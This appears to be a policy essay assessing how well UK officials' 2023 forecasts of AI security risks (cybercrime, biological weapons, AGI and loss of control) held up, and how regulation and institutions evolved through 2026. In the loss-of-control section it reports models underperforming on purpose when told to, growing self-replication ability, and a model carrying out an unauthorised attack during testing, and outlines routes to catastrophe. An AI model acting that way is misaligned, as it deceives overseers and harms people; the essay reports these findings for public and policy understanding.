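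Almost all of this is old crime made faster and cheaper, as Annex B predicted. The officials were less accurate about politics, where they expected risks such as deepfakes and personalised disinformation to become as significant as digital risks by 2025. Tugendhat shared the concern, but the Alan Turing Institute's findings on the 2024 elections gave it little support, whereas AI-assisted hacking has had many victims. The officials may still have been partly right, because a gradual loss of public trust is harder to measure and election results don't show it.

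The papers' forecast on open-source models, which anyone can download and strip of safeguards, was sound. In July 2026 AISI found that the best open model for hacking tasks was four to seven months behind the leading closed ones, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. A dangerous ability that appears first in a closed model may now be freely available within half a year.

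### Biological and chemical weapons

The papers were much less certain about weapons. According to the UK government's discussion paper, AI models could already give tailored scientific instructions, which someone might use to make a biological or chemical weapon. But experts disagreed about the size of the danger, and studies had not compared the help a model gave with what a web search would provide. The paper described the effect of existing systems as limited but expected to grow.

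Officials added in Annex B that an attacker would still need materials, equipment and practical skill gained in a laboratory. These barriers had been falling, and AI could make them fall faster. Terrorists might use AI sooner for propaganda, recruitment and planning, much as the Home Office had predicted in its counter-terrorism strategy that July.

Neither of Tugendhat's speeches warned specifically of AI-assisted biological weapons, but the government's papers and Sunak did in October 2023.

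In January 2024 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, published a study in which teams planned a hypothetical biological attack, some using a language model and the internet and others using the internet alone. RAND found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were. The result was reassuring about the models of 2023 but has little bearing on later ones.

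AISI's later results are more worrying. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, models first outscored biologists with doctorates on AISI's open-ended questions in early 2024 and have since outscored them by a wide margin. AISI also compared people without a scientific background who used advanced models with a similar group who had only the internet. Those with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable set of laboratory instructions (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). This does not contradict RAND, because AISI tested newer models on a different task. For this kind of written guidance, AI now offers far more than a web search, which largely answers the question the discussion paper left open.

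Developers have also become less sure that their own models are safe. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by researchers from many countries that Bengio chaired, several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons. In September 2026 Anthropic wrote that its 2025 models had been well below the level needed to help a skilled user with dangerous biological research, but that it could not "make that same assurance" about its current ones. It described five cases of worrying research by working scientists but did not claim that they meant any harm. Much of the knowledge needed to make a disease more dangerous is also useful for making a vaccine, so a company often can't tell from a request which purpose the user has in mind.

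None of this evidence concerns an actual attack. Annex B judged it "almost certain" that physical obstacles would continue to hold terrorists back. Good written instructions remove only one obstacle. Anthropic's list of the people behind its cases includes state-backed groups, criminals and spyware makers, but no terrorist organisations. That fits the forecast, although one company's records aren't enough to confirm it.

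### AGI and loss of control

Tugendhat went furthest beyond the papers on AGI. In Belfast he dismissed the idea of halting AI as a "King Canute like attempt to stop the inevitable", and he spoke of "when", not "if", superintelligent computers would arrive. The Government Office for Science, however, wrote in Annex A that development of an AGI capability "is not inevitable". The experts it consulted gave dates for the first AGI ranging from 2025 to 2070, and some thought it would never come. The office also pointed out that many who expected AGI soon had a commercial interest in saying so.

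The same office doubted that AGI was a useful idea for policy. A model that is very good at one thing, such as hacking, can be dangerous even if it is worse than people at many others. That has proved a better guide to the following three years than Tugendhat's focus on a single future threshold, since governments in 2026 worried about models because of their particular skills. Still, his view that AGI was becoming "more possible" has held up. In December 2025 AISI said it was plausible that current progress would lead to widely acknowledged AGI "in the coming years".

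Tugendhat's view of alignment matched that of the papers. The UK government's discussion paper also treated it as an unsolved problem. His remark about AGI "coding weapons" has a faint parallel in the paper, which mentions weapons design among the fields in which advanced AI agents might one day surpass human experts.

But the paper also explained what would have to happen before an AI system could take control from people, and Tugendhat never explained this. The system would need a disposition to reduce human control, either because somebody had told it to or because it had acquired a goal that its makers did not intend. It would also need the ability to overcome people's efforts to stop it. In 2023 the evidence for that ability was thin. In one study, 1,500 people wrote about a topic with the help of a language model that favoured one view, and many came to agree with that view, which suggested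 some capacity to manipulate. No system could yet copy itself between computers and keep running unaided. For the result to be catastrophic, AI would also have to gain some control over systems such as military or financial ones, and officials called this "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk".

In Annex A, the Government Office for Science described three routes to a catastrophe:

- A highly capable system pursues its goals in a way that harms people, and nobody can correct it or switch it off.
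- One company gets so far ahead that many vital systems depend on its model, which then fails.
- People hand over so much to systems they do not understand that they can no longer manage without them.

The paper's finding that an existential threat could not be ruled out is weaker than it may sound, because it gives no probability and would hold whether the odds were one in ten or one in a million. Tugendhat gave no probability either, and he did not tell his audience in Belfast that many experts thought such a threat highly unlikely.

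The office also wrote five scenarios for 2030, two of which somewhat resemble Tugendhat's two speeches. In "Advanced AI on a knife edge", a company releases what seems to be AGI, and testers can't tell whether it is hiding something from them. In "AI 'Wild West'", criminals use many moderately capable systems for scams, fraud and voice cloning, and the authorities struggle to keep up. The scenarios were not predictions, and their pessimism doesn't show what the office's experts expected, because the office deliberately left out any largely benign future and any new government action that might have improved matters.

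Between 2023 and 2025, the best models' success rate in AISI's tests of skills needed for self-replication rose from 5% to 60%. Models could also sometimes underperform on purpose when testers told them to, which would make dangerous abilities harder to detect. As of December 2025, AISI had no evidence that models spontaneously tried to self-replicate or underperform.

Evidence about disposition came later, in October 2026, when AISI published an investigation into why Claude Mythos 5 had carried out an unauthorised attack during testing. The attack was a real example of an advanced model taking harmful action without permission, and neither Tugendhat nor the officials had one like it in 2023. But it fell short of an attempt to escape human control, and it is little evidence of whether AI could ever threaten humanity's survival.

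## How the security framing was received and what became of it

### The response to Tugendhat

The press treated Tugendhat's CYBERUK speech as an answer to people who wanted to pause AI. City AM's *‘Genie won’t go back in the bottle’ on artificial intelligence* and Jersey Evening Post's *‘Genie won’t go back in the bottle’ on AI, says security minister* both led on his view that a pause would be misguided. They share whole passages, so both probably drew on the same agency copy. City AM also described the open letter that Elon Musk had signed the month before as a call for "a halt on new AI development". The signatories had asked for much less, and City AM's readers could easily have concluded that Tugendhat had rebutted them.

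His alternative to a pause got less space. City AM left out AGI and alignment. The Jersey paper quoted his call for a national mission on alignment, but only towards the end. Neither paper quoted anyone who disagreed with him.

The RUSI speech seems to have drawn little published comment. Critics that autumn wrote mostly about Sunak, the summit and the government's risk papers. Some of their criticism applies to arguments Tugendhat also made, but they were not responding to him.

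### Catastrophe and present harms

On 30 October 2023 more than 100 organisations and individuals, including the Trades Union Congress and the Open Rights Group, published an open letter to Sunak calling the summit a missed opportunity. They thought its subject was remote and speculative, and objected that its guest list favoured the companies that build frontier AI over the people it affects. They argued that algorithms were already causing workers to lose their jobs and marking down loan applicants because of who they were or where they lived.

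Several academics had made the same complaint a few days earlier, in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to PM speech on AI*. Mike Cook of King's College London said that Sunak's "emotive claims" about weapons and extinction distracted from risks "that are happening right now". Gina Neff of Cambridge thought most people's concerns were "not on the table". The technology site Gizmodo mocked the government's discussion paper for its "dystopian" scenarios and cited the linguist Emily Bender, who considers such talk irresponsible because it draws attention away from harms that people could fix. But much of what Gizmodo picked out from the paper, including cloned voices in fake kidnappings, phishing and cheap disinformation, was not speculative.

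Matt Clifford, who had negotiated the summit for Sunak, answered the critics on 8 November before MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, alongside Emran Mian, a senior DSIT official (*Oral evidence*, 2023). Clifford rejected the division into long-term and short-term risks because the next models were due within a year. He said that bias was a safety risk and that the summit had discussed it. The government's researchers had shown delegates a model that gave less ambitious advice when cues suggested the user was working class. Mian said that the split between civil society groups worried about the present and technical organisations worried about extinction was "massively oversold".

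Clifford also conceded part of the critics' case. He said the summit had focused "in particular on catastrophic risk", and that one question it had left open was whether bias and unequal economic effects counted as safety issues. The critics were therefore right about the summit's emphasis, but they went too far if they meant that it ignored everything else.

It is less clear whether the warnings drew attention away from present harms. The best evidence that they did came from Greg Clark, the committee's Conservative chair. He pointed out that a government standard for disclosing how public bodies use algorithms was voluntary and had produced only six reports in more than a year. The White Paper on AI had not mentioned it. Meanwhile, the White House was drafting detailed duties for US federal agencies that used AI in policing, immigration and housing. This shows that Whitehall gave present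 harms little attention, but it might have given them just as little without the summit.

Academics were divided on the extreme risks. Harish Tayyar Madabushi of the University of Bath told the Science Media Centre that language models had no "emergent reasoning abilities", so developers could release them without fear of hidden dangers. Later models' results in hacking tests have undermined his view. Nicole Wheeler, who studies biological risks at the University of Birmingham, thought the dangers in the government's paper were "not over-hyped". Nobody can withdraw an open-source model after its release, so in her view governments could not wait for evidence of harm. She also thought Britain was behind in dealing with the concrete harms AI was already causing.

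### Security as the lens

Ciaran Martin, a former head of the National Cyber Security Centre, attended the first day at Bletchley and came away thinking that the participants disagreed about what the problem was. In an essay for Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, he described three camps:

- "Doomers" think that people are about to create something cleverer than themselves, which could lead to extinction. Martin's example was the computer scientist Stuart Russell.
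- Optimists think the downsides are fairly mild. Meta sent two of them, its chief AI scientist Yann LeCun and the former Deputy Prime Minister Nick Clegg.
- "Securo-pragmatists", Martin's own camp, see a set of mostly useful technologies with various problems that people can manage.

Securo-pragmatists think that job losses, disinformation and the control of military systems have little in common and that each needs a different remedy, so Martin doubted that AI safety was a single thing. He wanted to apply one principle from cyber security, that systems should be secure by design and that their makers and operators should be liable if they are not.

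Martin also drew on cyber security to argue against alarm. A decade or two earlier, governments had warned in good faith of a "Cyber 9/11". The threat turned out to be "close to non-existent", and preparing for it took effort away from fixing the flawed software that let criminals and spies steal data on an industrial scale. Martin wrote that "hype hurts security". He thought Sunak's message had "faltered slightly" on this point, although he judged the summit a success and called the government's analysis of the risks credible.

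The precedent is a good reason to watch where money and staff go, but it is weaker as a prediction, because the attackers of the 2000s were limited by their own skill, and AI supplies skill. The comparison is less comforting than it was in 2023 because some models can now take over a small simulated network by themselves. Martin accepted that someone should monitor existential risk. He did not discuss Tugendhat, whose speech on fraud would fit the middle camp much better than his remarks about superintelligent computers would.

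Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute worried instead that people in national security look for enemies and so miss accidents. In *The Rapid Rise of Generative AI*, Janjeva, Harris and colleagues (2023) drew on interviews with more than 50 experts from government, universities, industry and civil society. They agreed with government officials that AI mostly amplifies old threats, and hoped this would dampen "unwarranted hysteria". But they wanted more attention to "improper AI adoption". An infrastructure operator or public body, afraid of missing out, might give an unreliable system a job it can't do safely.

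They also noticed that errors harm attackers less than defenders. A criminal whose language model writes malicious code that doesn't work loses little and can try again, but an analyst who trusts a wrong answer may let a serious breach through. The unreliability that kept generative AI out of the most sensitive government work in 2023 therefore did little to hinder the people the government was worried about.

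Janjeva and colleagues proposed red lines for settings where AI could take irreversible actions without human approval. They also warned that fear of "falling behind" adversaries could push countries into a race to the bottom. This warning is a serious objection to Tugendhat's argument about Russia and China.

The government's risk papers covered accidents as well, but ministers said much less about these in their speeches, perhaps because terrorism is easier to explain to an audience than a bad procurement decision.

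Jonathan Hall, the reviewer of terrorism law, feared that people were losing perspective. In *Generative AI, Drones, and Terrorism* (2024), a speech he gave in London on 22 October, he compared AI with two older technologies. Terrorists have used cars to kill people, as on Westminster Bridge in 2017, yet nobody proposes a moratorium on cars. Hall attributed this to ordinary regulation, such as safety approvals, driving tests and licences, rather than to counter-terrorism law. The internet developed with few such rules, and people now regard its role in terrorism with what he called "moral panic".

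Hall thought AI could turn out well or badly. Large models are expensive, and the few companies that can build them accept that their models need to be safe, much as carmakers do with cars. Small app makers and the billions of users are harder to regulate. Hall had made an Osama bin Laden chatbot on a popular platform that January, and he suspected that no rules for the big developers could have stopped him. He wanted lawmakers to set standards early and keep terrorism law up to date. He said it was "unthinkable" to ban or freeze the technology because someone might use it for terrorism. Tugendhat had also opposed a halt, but because he thought AI could not be stopped, whereas Hall thought good rules would make the risk tolerable.

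The comparison with cars works well for familiar kinds of attack but less well for biological weapons, because a car can only kill the people near it, while a disease spreads. Road safety also improved through long experience of accidents, and nobody would want to learn about engineered pathogens that way.

### Warnings without binding rules

The day after Clifford gave evidence, Donelan reported to the House of Commons on the summit, and MPs pressed her on why such grave warnings had led to no legislation. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023) records the debate. Matt Rodda, for Labour, repeated Sunak's warnings about terrorists and chemical weapons. He then asked how the government would compel a new company to join a voluntary scheme, and what would happen if an existing member stopped cooperating. He said the King's Speech had included a bill on London's pedicabs but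 not one on frontier AI.

Clark praised the summit but worried that other countries would write the rules. His own government had said in March that it expected to require regulators by law to take account of its AI principles, and that bill was missing too. Labour's Stephen Doughty asked that, if there was to be no legislation, the government at least carry out an urgent assessment of how hostile states were using AI for cyber, chemical and biological warfare, which was closer to Tugendhat's job. Donelan replied that the government was already working on misuse, at home and with other countries.

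Her main defence was that a bill would take about a year and the next models were due in six months, so an agreement to test them before release was more useful than a law that would arrive too late. She also repeated Sunak's point that ministers should understand the risks before legislating. "Absolutely, we will eventually have to legislate", she told Clark. She did not say what would happen if a company refused to take part.

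Clifford had already answered that question when he told the committee that the companies could "renege and walk away from it tomorrow", although he believed they had signed in good faith. He said OpenAI had been able to spend six months testing GPT-4 because it had no serious rival at the time, but he expected the commercial pressure to release its next model early to be "very large". He meant this to support the agreement, but it supports Rodda's position at least as well, because a voluntary deal relieves the pressure only while each company trusts the others to keep to it. Donelan was right that a law would have come too late for the next models, but that did not justify putting off drafting one.

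In February 2024 the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee published a report on large language models. The peers thought the government had moved too far towards a narrow concern with high-stakes safety, and they considered fears for human survival exaggerated. They judged a catastrophe with thousands of British deaths unlikely within three years, though they could not rule it out. They thought a sweeping law on language models would be premature, but they wanted mandatory safety tests for the riskiest models, with powers to suspend a release or order a recall, because they did not expect voluntary promises to be enough in the long run.

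Labour promised such rules for the most powerful models before it won the July 2024 election, but in office it has been slow to introduce them. The King's Speech of May 2026 contained no plans for further AI regulation, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* (2026). That August, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he would consider regulation to require testing before release if necessary, according to IT Pro's *Reports*. He also said that only the United States had the same early access to frontier models as Britain. When the government rejected the superintelligence bill in September, it left room for narrower measures on national security, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026).

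The voluntary system has worked better than Rodda feared, in that companies have kept giving the government their models to test. His questions are still unanswered, and Labour ministers would now have to answer them.

### The AI Safety Institute becomes the AI Security Institute

Peter Kyle, Labour's first Technology Secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he said that the new name matched what most people would expect such a body to do. He said its scientists were studying chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and how AI might undermine human control, and were not looking into freedom of speech or "deciding what counts as bias or discrimination". He also argued that businesses will adopt AI only if they can trust it.

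Clifford had called bias a safety risk. Kyle's change largely settled that argument within the institute, though not as the open letter's signatories had hoped. He kept some present harms in the institute's remit but dropped others, including discrimination. A new criminal misuse team would work directly with the Home Office on crime, including AI-generated images of child sexual abuse.

The new team gave the Home Office a formal link to the institute's research, which it had lacked when Tugendhat was there, though Kyle did not mention him. Kyle also kept the language of catastrophe. He said that Britain rejected "the doomsayers", then added that losing control of advanced AI, and AGI in particular, "would be catastrophic", which was more direct than anything Tugendhat said in his speeches as minister.

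The next Security Minister to make a major speech on AI was Dan Jarvis, who in opposition had asked Tugendhat about terrorist chatbots. Jarvis (2026), in *Security Minister’s speech to CYBERUK 2026*, told the conference in Glasgow that AI was "lowering the barrier to entry for our adversaries" and finding weaknesses in software faster than people could repair them. Tugendhat had predicted roughly this at the same conference three years earlier, and Jarvis described it as already happening. Jarvis also offered more than Tugendhat had, including £90 million for cyber resilience and a pledge for large companies to sign. He asked the frontier AI companies to help the government build automated defences for critical networks, and said that selling it ordinary security software would not be enough. He did not mention AGI or alignment.

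Yvette Cooper, then Foreign Secretary, took up the larger danger in July. Her essay for the think tank Chatham House, *Britain’s place in the new world order* (2026), listed AI with economic coercion and climate change among the forces making the world less stable. She warned that AI could become the "greatest security challenge of the next decade", according to The Next Web's *UK’s Cooper warns of an AI ‘Hiroshima’ and calls for global rules*. She argued that countries had agreed to control nuclear weapons only after seeing what they could do, and that "we cannot afford to wait for an AI equivalent of Hiroshima", as Bernama's *Uk's Cooper* quotes her.

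Tugendhat had quoted Oppenheimer to argue the reverse. The history fits Cooper's argument better, but it is also discouraging. The main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons dates from 1968, more than twenty years after Hiroshima, so even the bombing of a city did not produce quick agreement.

### The measures of October 2026

On 12 October the government announced "a suite of measures" against the risks of increasingly powerful AI (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). They included changes to legislation and new arrangements for responding to incidents, according to Muncaster's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (2026). Narayan gave a speech the same day at Imperial College London, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026). In *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* (2026), Woollacott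 asked whether the pledges went far enough. A Treasury package on 24 October, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), also aimed to keep the country safe from AI, though most of it was about spreading the technology and helping British AI companies grow.

On 13 October, MI5's director general, Ken McCallum, said the domestic security service was setting up an AI Threat Assessment Centre to "separate the bluster from the realities". Constantin (2026) reports in *MI5 opens an AI threat centre* that the centre is part of MI5 and draws on experts from AISI, the National Crime Agency and the National Cyber Security Centre. MI5 already had similar centres for terrorism and for threats from states.

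MI5 answers to the Home Secretary, so the centre gives the Home Secretary's side of government a role in judging AI threats that it did not have in 2023. McCallum said the centre would provide "a single version of the truth" where departments might otherwise offer competing views. That should help ministers who have to act quickly, but the evidence on some of these threats is thin, and a competing view may turn out to be right.

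McCallum said that MI5 had caught terrorists trying to use AI to improve their reconnaissance and methods of attack. His greatest fear about misuse was that AI would help someone develop a biological weapon, which has not happened. Egypt Independent's *UK in ‘new era of national security’ as AI supercharges rising threats* (2026) reports that he was also concerned that "comparatively low sophistication actors" would become more capable if governments did not set effective guardrails. Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity expert at King's College London whom Constantin quotes, was more worried about states and well-resourced groups, because AI "amplifies expertise that is already there". Some evidence supports both concerns, since models now help novices with laboratory instructions but the physical obstacles remain.

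McCallum also described AI as a risk in itself, according to Al-Monitor's *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026). A year earlier he had spoken cautiously, saying that AI might never "mean" any harm but that ignoring its potential to cause harm would be "reckless", as quoted in iNFOnews.ca's *MI5 chief says China is a daily threat to UK security* (2025). In 2026 he said that people had "no experience of facing an actor which is smarter than we are". The head of a security service was now making an argument very close to the one Martin had attributed to Russell and the doomers. On the same day, OpenAI told MPs that more incidents involving rogue AI might come to light.

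Pressure for binding rules has grown with these warnings. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes AISI as following "a delicate path" as calls for regulation get louder. It needs the companies' cooperation to test their models, but its findings are among the best arguments for making that cooperation mandatory. On 30 November, Downing Street published a letter that the AI Security Institute (2026) had sent to Andy Burnham the day before. That same week, Burnham warned that AI could outpace human control.
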